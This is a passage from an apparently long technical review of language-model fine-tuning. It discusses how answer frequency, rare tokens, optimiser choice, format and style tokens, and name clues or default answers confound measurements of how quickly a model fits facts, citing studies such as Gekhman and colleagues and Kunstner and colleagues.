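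Speicher and colleagues saw this happen with their random strings. A model first learned which letters a string contained but not their positions, a stage they call the Guessing-Phase. Its accuracy rose to the level of a random guess, which is 50 percent for a two-letter alphabet and 4 percent for 26 letters, and stayed there for a while. Pythia-1B and Phi-2.7B reached this plateau after about 8 epochs, and started to learn the letter at each position only after that.

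The order reversed in this second phase. Strings drawn from 13 or 26 letters reached perfect accuracy first, while strings drawn from 2 or 4 letters reached it last or not at all within 100 epochs. The same thing happened when the researchers kept all 26 letters but made "a" much more frequent. A narrow set of answers raised the early score but slowed the learning of specific strings. An early correct answer to a question with few possible answers is therefore poor evidence that the model knew that particular fact.

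Guessing by frequency speeds up fitting for all common answers if speed is measured by loss, but only for the most common answer if it is measured by the first correct answer. Suppose "Paris" is the answer to 10 of 100 training questions and "London" is the answer to more. The probability of "Paris" may rise to about 0.10, which lowers its loss to 2.3. But as long as "London" has a higher probability, greedy decoding never produces "Paris", and none of the ten "Paris" examples counts as fitted.

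Rare answers, meanwhile, have to overtake "London". Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Prior Barriers*, give a theory of how much this costs. They define the prior barrier $B$ as the logarithm of the ratio between the pretrained model's support for the strongest competitor and its support for the target. They then prove that, above a certain minimum, a number of training examples

$$n \ge \frac{8}{\epsilon}\left(B+\log\frac{1}{m\delta}\right)$$

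is enough to bring the weight on competitors below $\delta$. Here $\epsilon$ is the evidence that an average example provides against the hardest competitor, and $m$ is the weight that the model gave to the neighbourhood of the target at the start. A competitor with 50 times the target's support has a barrier of 3.9 and adds about $31/\epsilon$ examples to the requirement. The result is an upper bound, and it treats fine-tuning as Bayesian updating over broad concepts, so it can't predict the epoch at which a single fact will fit. The barrier in the theory comes from pretraining, but a common answer in the fine-tuning data should raise a similar one during training.

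Repetition of a whole fact also speeds up fitting. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, trained small models, mostly from scratch, on facts about companies and scored them by exact match. The models were more likely to memorise facts that occurred more often, and later facts overwrote earlier ones. In fine-tuning, a question that appears three times in the dataset gets three updates per epoch, so measuring fitting speed in epochs makes the question look easier to learn than it was.

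### Rare tokens and the optimiser

A rare token is the correct next token in few examples, so few updates raise its probability. In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) trained GPT2-Small from scratch on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They sorted the tokens by frequency into groups that each made up about a tenth of the data. Stochastic gradient descent made little or no progress on the rarest groups, while Adam made progress on all of them.

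They explain the difference with a simplified problem in which each token has its own parameter $w_k$ and a share $\pi_k$ of the data. Gradient descent with learning rate $\alpha$ gives

$$w_k^{(t)}=(1-\alpha\pi_k)^t\,w_k^{(0)},$$

where $w_k$ measures the remaining error. The learning rate can't go much above $1/\pi_1$, or training becomes unstable for the most common token. At that rate, the error on the most common token disappears in one step, while a token a thousand times rarer needs about 690 steps to lose half of its error. With Adam's sign-like steps, $\pi_k$ cancels out.

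The effect also appeared in smaller models when every step used the whole dataset, so it does not depend on rare tokens being absent from most batches. Batch size still seems to matter in language models. *Is your batch size the problem?* (2025) found that stochastic gradient descent could handle rare tokens when batches were small, and concluded that uneven frequencies alone do not make it perform worse than Adam. Kunstner and colleagues found that frequency makes no difference when the inputs are nearly orthogonal, meaning that they have almost nothing in common, because the model then learns each one separately.

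Adam may not completely remove the disadvantage for rare tokens. *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (Kar, 2026) attributes this to the way Adam divides each step by a running estimate of the size of recent gradients. A rare token produces a large gradient when it finally appears, so the estimate jumps and shrinks the upward step. The estimate then decays during the long gap before the token's next appearance, so the many small downward steps are barely reduced. As a result, the token settles at a probability below its true frequency.

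The shortfall grows as the gap between a token's appearances gets longer relative to the memory of the running estimate. Kar derived a formula for RMSProp, a close relative of Adam, assuming that the model ignores context and that tokens appear at regular intervals. A token's predicted probability ends up at 77 percent of its true frequency when the gap equals the memory, and at 3 percent when the gap is ten times as long. In the 2024 experiment on Known and Unknown facts, an epoch lasted 48 steps. By Kar's formula, a token that appears once per epoch would reach 99 percent of its frequency with a memory of 1,000 steps, but only about half with a memory of 20 steps. Kar's experiments used a context-free model and a small language model trained from scratch, so they do not show how much the bias delays a specific answer in fine-tuning.

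Tang, Zhiyanov and Lécuyer (2025), in *On the Performance of Differentially Private Optimization with Heavy-Tail Class Imbalance*, started from pretrained GPT-2 models, which makes their experiment closer to the case of interest. They trained with differential privacy, which limits the influence of each example and adds noise to the gradients. On a small text dataset, all four optimisers learned the most frequent token well. For a token with about 30,000 occurrences, gradient descent reached 66 percent accuracy and the other three reached 73 to 75 percent. All four did about equally badly on the rarest tokens.

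Tang and colleagues describe a milder version of the effect in their simpler experiments. They suspect that pretraining makes the examples more nearly orthogonal, which would fit Kunstner and colleagues' exception. But the added noise itself does the most damage to the weak signal from rare tokens, so the result does not establish how ordinary fine-tuning behaves. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) argues that frequent, easy tokens use up the training signal before a model learns the rare ones. This is plausible for the first steps, but a token's gradient shrinks as the model fits it, so the easy tokens should soon stop dominating. When a model is fine-tuned on facts with Adam, token frequency is probably a less serious confound than the answer's length and its frequency among answers to similar questions.

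### The same bias in the Known label

Sampling the model before fine-tuning doesn't fully avoid these problems, because the model is also more likely to produce a short, common answer by chance. The counts that Gekhman and colleagues give differ greatly between types of question ([E] stands for a name).

| Question | HighlyKnown | MaybeKnown | WeaklyKnown | Unknown | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
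| Which country is [E] located in? | 4,387 | 2,628 | 511 | 364 | 7,890 |
| Where was [E] born? | 369 | 1,884 | 1,498 | 4,170 | 7,921 |
| What type of music does [E] play? | 236 | 3,410 | 1,892 | 1,978 | 7,516 |
| What is the capital of [E]? | 4,160 | 1,634 | 449 | 572 | 6,815 |

Only 5 percent of the country questions are Unknown, compared with 53 percent of the birthplace questions. There are about 200 countries, most with short names, and many thousands of birthplaces, so guessing must account for some of the difference. The model may also have learned more about countries in pretraining, since models are more likely to learn frequent facts. Guessing common answers can't be the whole explanation, because only 8 percent of the capital questions are Unknown even though few places share a capital.

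The model's answers to the music questions look more like guesswork. The model was consistently right on only 3 percent of the questions, but 71 percent are MaybeKnown or WeaklyKnown. A model would produce this pattern if it picked from a short list of genres and its pick varied with the prompt. It would also produce this pattern if it had learned a lot about the artists but the genre labels were loose.

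Even HighlyKnown examples can include guesses. A model that answered "United States" to every country question would be right about every American place under all ten prompts. But a single default answer would have to be correct for 56 percent of the questions to produce 4,387 HighlyKnown examples, so the model was very likely distinguishing between places.

Gekhman and colleagues kept the mix of question types constant, so differences between types, such as questions about birthplaces and questions about countries, cannot fully explain why the Unknown examples were fitted more slowly. Within a type, however, the Known examples may have shorter and more common answers, and the design does not balance answer length or frequency.

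The WeaklyKnown category is the most exposed to luck. Suppose the model has no idea where someone was born but samples the right city 2 percent of the time because it is a common answer. In 160 independent samples, the probability of at least one hit is

$$1-0.98^{160}\approx 0.96,$$

which would make the example Known. With a 0.5 percent chance per sample, the probability is still 55 percent. The example in the paper of a WeaklyKnown fact, that Scott McGrew is a journalist, could well be such a case. The model's other answers were "film director", "actor" and "musician", as if it were running through common occupations.

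These figures are upper estimates because the samples were not independent, as each prompt was used for 16 of them. If all 16 samples under each prompt gave the same answer, there would be only ten independent draws, and the probability of a hit would fall to 18 percent. Sampling at temperature 0.5 also makes unlikely answers rarer, since for one-token answers it squares each probability and rescales the results to sum to one. This changes nothing if 50 answers have a probability of 2 percent each. But if one answer has 50 percent and 25 others have 2 percent each, the chance of sampling a particular one of the 25 drops to 0.15 percent, and the chance of hitting it in 160 independent samples drops to 22 percent. Lucky guesses are therefore most likely when the model gives no answer a much higher probability than the rest, which is also when it has the least prior knowledge.

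The fine-tuned models answered at most 3.2 percent of Unknown test questions correctly, which supports the Unknown label. The same check gives much less support to the WeaklyKnown label, because accuracy on those questions reached at most 17.2 percent, compared with 69.9 percent for MaybeKnown and 98.7 percent for HighlyKnown. If the model had already stored most WeaklyKnown facts and only needed help recalling them, it should have answered more than about one in six correctly after fine-tuning. The facts may have been stored, and this kind of training may have failed to make the model recall them. But the 17.2 percent may also include guesses, since a common answer is as easy to guess after fine-tuning as before.

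More sampling would make the Unknown group purer but the Known group less pure. Gekhman and colleagues found that with fewer than ten prompts, the fine-tuned model answered more of the supposedly Unknown questions correctly. But each extra attempt also gives the model another chance to guess correctly by luck, and a question it guesses is then counted as Known.

Requiring several correct samples instead of one excludes more lucky guesses. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi separated codes that the original model got right in at least 10 percent of 50 samples from codes it got right less often. The first group took an average of 1.0 epoch to learn, and the second took 3.4. A guesser with a 2 percent chance of being right per sample would get at least one of 50 independent samples right 64 percent of the time, but would get at least five right, as the first group required, only 0.3 percent of the time.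 A higher threshold does not exclude default answers, however, because a model that always says "United States" gets every American place right in every sample.

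## How much of the early drop in loss is format and style?

Most training programs log one loss per step, averaged over all the tokens in the batch. Some of these are answer tokens, which carry the content the researcher wants to test. The others are format tokens, which carry template, layout or style, such as brackets, field names and stock phrases like "The answer is". There are often far more format tokens than answer tokens, and the model learns them quickly because they are nearly the same in every example. A steep early drop in the average loss can therefore come almost entirely from the format tokens.

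### A forty-token example

Suppose that every response in a dataset has 36 format tokens and 4 answer tokens. At first the model gives each format token a probability of about 14 percent, because it has no way of knowing which of many reasonable templates the dataset uses. This corresponds to a loss of 2 nats, the unit of the loss when the logarithm is natural. A few dozen steps later, the loss on each format token is down to 0.05, while the loss on each answer token has gone from 5 to 4.5. (The numbers are invented.)

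| | Tokens | Loss per token, before | Loss per token, after | Total before | Total after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format | 36 | 2.00 | 0.05 | 72.0 | 1.8 | 70.2 |
| Answer | 4 | 5.00 | 4.50 | 20.0 | 18.0 | 2.0 |
| All | 40 | 2.30 | 0.50 | 92.0 | 19.8 | 72.2 |

The total loss falls by 78 percent, and 97 percent of that fall comes from the format. The loss on the answer falls by only 10 percent. The probability of a typical answer token rises from 0.7 to 1.1 percent, so the model is still very unlikely to produce the answer.

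In general, if a share $f$ of the tokens are format tokens, and the loss falls by $\Delta_F$ on each of them and by $\Delta_A$ on each answer token, the format's share of the total fall is

$$\frac{f\,\Delta_F}{f\,\Delta_F+(1-f)\,\Delta_A}.$$

With $f=0.9$, the loss on an answer token must fall nine times as far as the loss on a format token for the two groups to contribute equally. This is impossible in the example, because even if the model had learned the answer perfectly in the same time, the answer tokens would have contributed only 20 nats of the 90-nat drop in loss.

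The remaining loss is more informative, because 18 of its 19.8 nats are on the answer tokens. The level at which the curve flattens out therefore depends mostly on the answer. The steep drop before it depends mostly on the format, so the slope of the average loss is a poor measure of how quickly the model learns the answer. Counting epochs to the first correct answer works better, because the answer tokens have to be right. But exact match also requires the right format, so this count includes the time the model needed to learn the template.

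### Dilution in long reasoning traces

Easy tokens also make comparisons of loss between two datasets misleading. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* examined this with chains of thought, the long texts in which a model works through a problem before it answers. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b wrote solutions to the same roughly 500,000 mathematical problems, and the researchers kept only those with the correct final answer. They then fine-tuned four student models on each model's solutions.

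Students trained on gpt-oss solutions did better on mathematics tests than students trained on DeepSeek-R1 solutions, even though their training loss settled higher, at about 0.6 compared with 0.2 to 0.3. Their average accuracy over five benchmarks was about 5 percentage points higher for the three Qwen students and 21 points higher for Llama-3.1-8B (50.5 compared with 29.5 percent). Training for longer, or allowing the students to write longer solutions, did not close the gap.

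The researchers looked at individual tokens in one student, Qwen3-8B, to explain why loss was lower on DeepSeek-R1's solutions than on gpt-oss's. About 55 percent of the tokens in the DeepSeek-R1 solutions had a loss below 0.1 before training, and about 75 percent did afterwards. Many of these tokens were part of routine steps such as simple sums. On words that mark a turn in the reasoning, such as "Perhaps" and "Thus", the average loss fell from 3.54 to 1.53 (57 percent) for DeepSeek-R1 and from 4.08 to 1.78 (56 percent) for gpt-oss, so the student made about the same progress on both sets. The overall average was lower for DeepSeek-R1 mainly because its solutions contained more routine tokens.

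The researchers picked these words from the tokens that still had the highest loss after training, so the comparison covers only the hardest part of the text. It still shows that one dataset can have half the loss of another even when the student has learned its difficult parts no better. The mechanism differs slightly from the forty-token example. A token whose loss is near zero from the start lowers the average but adds nothing to the drop, so it makes a dataset look well fitted. A format token that starts at 2 nats and falls to 0.05 also makes the fitting look fast.

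### Topic, style and facts

In *Dissecting Learning and Forgetting in Language Model Finetuning*, Zhang and Wu (2024) estimated how much of the drop in loss reflects factual learning. They fine-tuned GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models on up to a million biomedical abstracts. To find out what the models were learning, they had ChatGPT rewrite 1,000 abstracts, changing only the topic, only the style or only the facts. One topic rewrite turned an abstract about a rare cancer into a passage about financial fraud with the same sentence structure.

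If two versions $A$ and $B$ of a document differ only in style, the difference between their losses measures how strongly the model prefers one style to the other:

$$\log\frac{p(\text{style }A)}{p(\text{style }B)}\approx \ell(B)-\ell(A),$$

averaged over many documents. The same calculation works for topics, and for true and false versions of the facts. By following these differences through training, Zhang and Wu could divide the total drop in loss into parts.

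Most of the drop came from the models' growing preference for biomedical topics and academic style, and only a small part came from facts. For the first ten tokens of a document, the models acquired most of this preference within 1,000 to 10,000 abstracts, or roughly 16 to 160 steps at the batch size of 64. They learned facts slowly and about equally at all positions in the text.

Learning rate and the number of trained parameters also affect comparisons between runs. A higher learning rate strengthened the preferences for topic and style but did not increase factual learning, so it can produce a larger drop in loss without adding knowledge. Low-rank adapters trained only a few hundredths of a percent as many parameters as full fine-tuning. Llama 2 7B learned topic and style about as well with them, but it learned fewer facts when there was a lot of data. An adapter run and a full run may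 therefore have similar early loss curves even if they go on to learn different amounts.

The division between the three parts is approximate, so the order of learning is more certain than the exact proportions. In one factual rewrite, "immature myeloid cells" became "inexperienced femoral cells", which is odd English as well as false. A model could assign the original a higher probability because of its wording, and this would count as factual learning. Moving an abstract from medicine to finance also removes its medical terminology, which Zhang and Wu acknowledge belongs to both content and style, so some knowledge may have been counted in the topic part.

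An experiment with training on selected tokens suggests that the tokens a model predicts easily contribute little to its gains from fine-tuning. In *PriFT*, Wang, Salzmann and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 10,000 medical exam questions and measured its average accuracy on three medical tests.

| Tokens used for training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 31.4% |
| All | 33.4% |
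| The half that the pretrained model found most probable | 30.6% |
| The half that the pretrained model found least probable | 35.7% |

Training on only the easier half of the tokens, those the pretrained model found more probable, left the model slightly worse than no training at all. But the improbable half contains unfamiliar format as well as content, so the experiment separates easy tokens from hard ones rather than format from answers. Accuracy rose to 35.8 percent when the researchers kept all tokens but weighted each by its pretrained probability, even though this also favours the easy ones.

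### Finding the tokens that change

Two earlier methods identify format and style tokens directly. The first compares a base model, which has only been pretrained, with an assistant made from it by further training, often called alignment tuning. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) had the assistant version of Llama 2 answer 1,000 questions. At every position in its answers, they gave the base model the same preceding text and checked how highly it ranked the token the assistant had produced. The base model ranked that token first at 77.7 percent of positions and among the top three at 92.2 percent.

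The tokens on which the two models differed were usually stylistic, such as "Thank", "However" or "Here", or part of a refusal or safety warning. Words that carried knowledge mostly ranked first in both models. The differences were largest at the start of an answer, much as Zhang and Wu found for topic and style. *Nudging* (2024) applied the same kind of analysis to larger models, including Llama-2-70b and Gemma-2-27b, and found that the base model and the assistant disagreed more often where the base model was uncertain.

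The comparison can make the base model look more knowledgeable than it is, because the base model predicts each token from the assistant's preceding text, as in teacher forcing. After "The capital of France is", nearly any model continues with "Paris". The important choice may have come earlier, when the assistant began that sentence. The method also compares two finished models, so it can't show when in training the style tokens changed.

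The second method classifies training tokens by how their loss changes after a model is fine-tuned on shuffled data. *Disentangling Reasoning Tokens and Boilerplate Tokens For Language Model Fine-tuning* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applies it to examples of tool use, in which a model reasons about a request and then calls a function. Ye and colleagues took 1 percent of the data, randomly reassigned the responses to different requests, and fine-tuned a model on the mismatched pairs. The model could still learn the template from these pairs, but not how a response depends on its request. The researchers then classed a token as boilerplate if its loss was no higher in the fine-tuned model than in the original, and as reasoning if it was higher.

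Ye and colleagues could check the method only on unmistakable format tokens, such as brackets and field names. In that check, it misclassified 0.8 percent of tokens in one dataset and 2.6 percent in the other. These figures don't measure how often the method mistakes content for boilerplate, but their examples suggest that it can. In one response, the method classed only the "smart_phones" part of a function name as reasoning when the name first appeared. When the name appeared again as the function to call, the method classed all of it as boilerplate, because the model could copy it from the preceding text.

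The method therefore identifies tokens that a model can predict without the matching request, which is a wider category than format. It would probably classify a common answer such as "London" as boilerplate, because training on mismatched pairs raises the probability of common answers. This is useful for research on fitting speed, where such answers are a confound.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

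These findings bear on the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in their 2023 paper on a model called LIMA. The hypothesis is that a language model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it which format and style to use with its users. Zhou and colleagues based this on their finding that 1,000 carefully chosen examples were enough to turn a pretrained model into a good assistant.

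The best evidence for the hypothesis comes from experiments without any fine-tuning. Lin and colleagues gave base models a fixed prompt with general instructions and three sample answers in the style of an assistant. On a set of 1,000 varied requests, base models with this prompt matched or surpassed versions of Mistral-7b and Llama-2-70b that developers had fine-tuned as assistants. The prompt did not change any parameters, and three samples can't contain the answers to 1,000 requests, so the knowledge in the answers must have come from pretraining.

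*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) defines the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on it. This length includes any examples, prompts or parameter changes the program uses, but excludes the pretrained model if the definition is conditional on that model. The hypothesis is then that many tasks need long programs without a pretrained model but only short ones with it. In tests on mathematics, translation and instruction following, with models of 3 to 32 billion parameters, programs of 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance on some of the tasks, and even shorter programs may be possible.

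But an update that is small for learning a task may still have room for many facts. A random seven-digit number takes about 23 bits to store, so 151 kilobytes, or 1.2 million bits, can hold some 50,000 of them. An update of this size could teach a model thousands of new facts and still count as superficial. Gekhman and colleagues showed that fine-tuning can add facts, since their model eventually reproduced every Unknown answer in its training data.

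There is also evidence against the hypothesis as it applies to abilities. Vergara-Browne and colleagues cite critics who found that performance on many tasks keeps improving through a large amount of further training, which would be surprising if the model only had to learn a style. Their own results are mixed. For a model with only pretraining, reaching the best scores could take programs of megabytes or even gigabytes. After the developers' further training, programs several orders of magnitude shorter were enough. They interpret the further training as bringing out what the model already contained, but it is a lot of training for a change of style.

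Sun and Dredze (2024), in *Amuro & Char*, fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B from different points in its pretraining. Fine-tuning helped most on tasks where the original model, tested with a few solved examples, never improved during pretraining. One such task was judging whether one sentence follows from another. This pattern suggests that fine-tuning taught the model the tasks, but Sun and Dredze also found that more pretraining could improve a model in ways that became visible only after fine-tuning, as one would expect if fine-tuning brought out a latent ability.

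Style and ability are hardest to separate in reasoning. The solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss were all correct and covered the same problems, but DeepSeek-R1 more often jumped to a new idea without following up the last one, and its students picked up this habit. If that is a difference of style, then style changed one student's accuracy by 21 points. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) likewise argues that reasoning abilities may be less superficial than earlier work on chat assistants suggested.

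The hypothesis is therefore well supported for the tone and layout of a chat assistant, uncertain for reasoning, and wrong for facts that the model lacked. Where it holds, it doesn't support treating an early drop in loss as evidence of prior knowledge. If fine-tuning mainly teaches style, most of the drop comes from learning style, and the drop will be about as steep for questions that the model can't answer.

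### Scoring only the answer tokens

The simplest remedy is to train on the whole response but record the loss only on the answer tokens. In the forty-token example, the recorded loss would then fall by 10 percent instead of 78. This takes almost no extra work if the researcher knows where the answer begins and ends.

It does not remove the format completely, however, because the probability of an answer also depends on whether the model expects an answer of that form. For an answer $y$ that appears only in the format $F$,

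$$-\log p(y)=-\log p(F)-\log p(y\mid F).$$

Suppose the correct answers are bare city names, but the model initially gives this format a probability of 0.1 because it favors full sentences. When the answer is a bare city name, the model gives the right city a probability of 0.6 if it has already learned the fact and 0.001 if it hasn't. Training then teaches it only the format.

| | Probability, before | Probability, after | Loss, before | Loss, after | Fall |
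|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City the model knew | 0.06 | 0.6 | 2.81 | 0.51 | 2.30 |
| City it did not know | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 9.21 | 6.91 | 2.30 |

The loss on each answer falls by 2.30 nats, although the model has learned nothing about either city. This is an 82 percent drop for the known answer and a 25 percent drop for the unknown one, so a relative measure would make the known answer appear to fit much faster. The difference in nats between two answers in the same format is a safer measure, because the format term cancels out.

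A similar effect appears in a real training run in *Rethinking Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Shi, Kou and colleagues, 2025). Shi and colleagues marked the reasoning and the final answer in each response with special tags and, in one variant, trained only on the answer part. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B this way on grade-school mathematics problems, the answer loss was at first higher than in ordinary fine-tuning, which they attribute to the tags, but later fell below it. Part of the early fall in the answer loss was therefore probably the model getting used to the tags.

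Their work also shows why scoring only the answer tokens is better than training only on them. For four of five models, answer-only training gave clearly higher accuracy than training on the full tagged responses. But after answer-only training, Qwen3-8B used the correct tags in only 59 percent of its solutions to the grade-school problems, compared with 99.8 percent after full training. A researcher scoring by exact match would count many correct answers as failures.

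Shi and colleagues solve this by training on full responses first and then on the answers alone. This scored between 1.0 and 7.7 points higher than ordinary fine-tuning, depending on the model, on a measure that weights accuracy at 70 percent and format at 30 percent. The second stage adds training, so the emphasis on answers may not account for the whole gain.

Even a clean answer score remains sensitive to the answer's length and to how common it is.

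### A format warm-up before timing starts

A researcher can also teach the model the format before the timed run. This warm-up uses the same template as the main dataset but unrelated content, and continues until the loss on the format tokens stops falling. In the forty-token example, the total loss in the timed run would then start at 21.8 instead of 92 and fall to 19.8. All of this 9 percent drop would come from the answer.

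The mismatched pairs that Ye and colleagues trained on come close to a warm-up of this kind. The first stage of Shi and colleagues' method also teaches the format, but it doesn't come close to such a warm-up because it uses the same questions and answers as the second stage. The model has already trained on every answer when the second stage begins, so the speed of that stage can't serve as evidence of what the model knew before the first stage.

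How much a warm-up matters depends on the model. Sun and Dredze tested fine-tuned models with prompts in the training format and with plain instructions. Matching the training format made a large difference for models fine-tuned from early pretraining checkpoints, but little difference for those from later checkpoints. Without a warm-up, comparing the fitting speed of a weak and a strong model therefore partly measures how well each handles an unfamiliar format.

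A warm-up removes only the part of style that the model learns quickly. Zhang and Wu found that beyond about the hundredth token of a document, the preferences for topic and style were weaker but kept growing as they added data. Short factual answers end before that point, but in long responses style can still contribute to the drop in loss after the warm-up.

It is also hard to choose the content of the warm-up. If it uses facts the model already knows, it trains the model to recall facts as well as to use the template. Some of the benefit of prior knowledge then appears as a lower starting loss in the timed run, which the slope does not capture, so the starting loss needs to be recorded too. Training on facts the model does not know may damage recall, as it did over many epochs in Gekhman and colleagues' experiment. Random or mismatched answers avoid the first problem but may teach the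 model to ignore the question.

Finally, unrelated content does not teach the model the regularities that link questions to answers in the main dataset. The model still learns these during the timed run, and they can help it fit the answers quickly even without prior knowledge.

### Separate curves

Researchers can also keep the format and report separate loss curves for format tokens and answer tokens. Ye and colleagues did this for a training method that gave more weight to reasoning tokens. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, their method considerably lowered the loss on reasoning tokens but left the loss on boilerplate about the same, so an average over all tokens would have understated the change. Average scores on tool-use tests also rose, from 52.5 to 59.3 for LLaMA3-8B and from 55.4 to 60.0 for LLaMA3.1-8B.

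Separate curves are the most informative of the three remedies for seeing what a run has learned, and they can be combined with a warm-up. But an answer curve averages over examples. If the loss on half of the answers falls from 5 to 0 and the loss on the other half stays at 5, the curve ends at 2.5, as it would if the loss on every answer had fallen to 2.5. A researcher making a claim about one fact therefore needs the curve for that fact.

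The curves also don't separate the causes of a drop in loss, because the predictions of format and answer tokens depend on many of the same parameters. In the city names example, learning the format lowered the loss on the answer tokens, which would appear as a drop in the answer curve.

### Reasoning traces and code

All three remedies require a researcher to decide which tokens are format, which is unclear in many datasets. Lin and colleagues count words such as "However" as style, while the study of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss counts similar words, such as "Thus" and "Wait", among the key tokens of the reasoning. A drop in loss on these connecting words is therefore a change of style under the first classification and progress in reasoning under the second. The second classification also counts simple sums as routine, although a wrong digit in a sum can ruin a solution and "Thus" can often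 be left out.

Ye and colleagues found it impractical to label such tokens by hand. In "I should call the get_weather function", for example, "should call" may be a stock phrase or may express a decision. Code has the same problem. Indentation in Python looks like layout but determines which instructions a loop repeats, and brackets can be pure formatting or can change the result of a calculation.

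One could count part of a response as content if removing it harms the student trained on that response. The study of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss did something similar by deleting a random tenth of the reasoning steps from every solution and training the students again. The students of gpt-oss lost more accuracy than those of DeepSeek-R1, some of which improved on certain tests. This indicates that the DeepSeek-R1 solutions contained more dispensable material, but not which steps or tokens were dispensable.

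Scoring only the final answer avoids the decision, but under teacher forcing the model has the complete correct reasoning in its context when it predicts the answer, and the last line of that reasoning often states the result. The model can then copy the result, just as it can copy the repeated function name in Ye and colleagues' data. The loss on the answer therefore soon falls to near zero, whether or not the model could have solved the problem on its own.

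## What if the answer can be guessed or inferred?

A model can answer a question correctly without having stored the fact if it can guess or infer the answer from the question, the other training examples or the answer's first tokens. Scoring only the answer tokens doesn't reveal this, because the answer is correct either way. There are four common ways this happens, each with a test that detects it.

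| Source of the answer | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| A clue in the question | What is the native language of Jean Marais? (French, since Jean is a typical French name) | Swap the name for one without the clue |
| A default for the question type | What is Edwin Wallock's occupation? (Actor, a common answer to such questions) | Hide the name |
| A rule that other training examples teach | What is the gene symbol for superoxide dismutase 1? (SOD1, which abbreviates the name) | Hold out examples that follow the rule |
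| Earlier tokens of the same answer | Who painted the Mona Lisa? (After "Leon", the model can predict "ardo") | Score only the token that decides between plausible answers |

A clue in the name raises the probability of the answer before fine-tuning starts. Default answers can come from pretraining or build up during fine-tuning, and rules build up when many examples change the model in the same direction. Earlier tokens in the answer lower the loss on later ones, but they don't help the model predict the first token.

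### Clues in names

*E-BERT* (Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze, 2019) reports that BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words, correctly gave French as Jean Marais's native language but gave Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name. The second answer casts doubt on whether the first reflected knowledge.

Poerner and colleagues measured the effect on LAMA, a benchmark that states facts as sentences with a missing word. They first deleted questions whose answer is part of the subject's name, such as the manufacturer of the Fiat Multipla. They then deleted questions about people if BERT associated the first name or the surname with the correct language, country or city. BERT's accuracy fell from 29.2 percent to 22.3 percent after the first deletion and to 20.2 percent after the second. A version of BERT that received an identifying vector in place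 of the subject's name scored 29.1 percent on the full benchmark and 28.2 percent on the reduced one. The deleted questions were therefore easy mainly because of the names. BERT may still have known some of those facts, even if it could also guess them from the names.

This test involved no fine-tuning, but a model should also need fewer steps to fit an answer that a helpful name has already made more likely.

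Invented names make a cleaner test, because a model can't have stored facts about people who don't exist. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (*Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, 2024) put such names into sentences for the model to complete. They counted a prediction as confident if it was among the model's top three for at least five phrasings. For Llama 2 7B, they collected 8,414 confident predictions with a single identifiable source, such as the name or a default suggested by the wording. A model can therefore give the same answer to many prompts without recalling it from memory, so the HighlyKnown label doesn't exclude clues in names either.

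Saynova and colleagues also checked 1,209 facts that other researchers had treated as stored in GPT-2 XL because the model completed them correctly. They judged that 510 of these completions probably relied on shortcuts. The number is rough because their filters don't show whether the model used an available shortcut, and they miss some shortcuts.

*When the Text Is Silent* (2026) applied a name-swap test to three newer models, asking questions about public figures that the accompanying text did not answer. It measured how much more often the models' answers matched the person's record with the real name than with paired synthetic names. This difference estimates how much memory contributes beyond any clues the names share. The models also treated slightly misspelled names as referring to the original person, so a substitute name has to be clearly different.

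Names matter only for some kinds of questions. In *Evaluating Contextually Mediated Factual Recall in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026), the answer depended on the surrounding context, and replacing English names with Arabic, Japanese, Korean or Chinese ones typically changed accuracy by about 1 percent or less. Researchers need the swap test mainly for attributes that names suggest, such as nationality, language and birthplace.

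### Default answers

Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, tested whether BERT's predictions depended on the facts or on the wording of the question. They built a dataset with the same 41 relations as LAMA, but with every answer within a relation equally common.

| | LAMA | Balanced dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Questions covered by the five most common answers | 48% | 8% |
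| Questions covered by BERT's five most common predictions | 58% | 52% |
| BERT's accuracy | 30.4% | 16.5% |

BERT kept giving the same few answers even though they were now rarely right. Cao and colleagues then hid the subject, so BERT saw only the equivalent of "someone was born in ___". For more than half of the relations, the distribution of these predictions correlated above 0.6 with the distribution for the full sentences.

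For a single training example, a researcher can measure what the name contributes by calculating

$$\log p(y\mid\text{name, question})-\log p(y\mid\text{question}).$$

If a model gives "actor" a probability of 0.20 for Edwin Wallock and 0.18 with the name hidden, the name contributes only 0.1 nats, so the answer is almost entirely a default. But a large difference doesn't prove that the model has the fact, because hiding "Jean Marais" removes the clue in the name as well as the person's identity. A researcher therefore needs to test with the name hidden to detect defaults, and with the name swapped to detect clues.

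Solved examples in the prompt can also make guessing easier. Cao and colleagues found that such examples helped BERT recognise what type of answer a question called for, such as a city, but not which city. Gekhman and colleagues included four solved questions in every prompt they gave PaLM 2 in their sorting procedure. If PaLM 2 responds to examples as BERT did, this made correct guesses more likely.

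Fine-tuning can also teach a model to rely on defaults. Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, built two training sets from questions about countries, sports and occupations. The only answers in both sets were "USA", "Soccer" and "Actor", but one set covered well-known people and organisations and the other covered obscure ones. They then tested the models on the same types of questions, but with other answers. Accuracy was 44.5 percent after training on the well-known subjects and 37.4 percent after training on the obscure ones. The model trained on obscure subjects also attended less to the name in the question.

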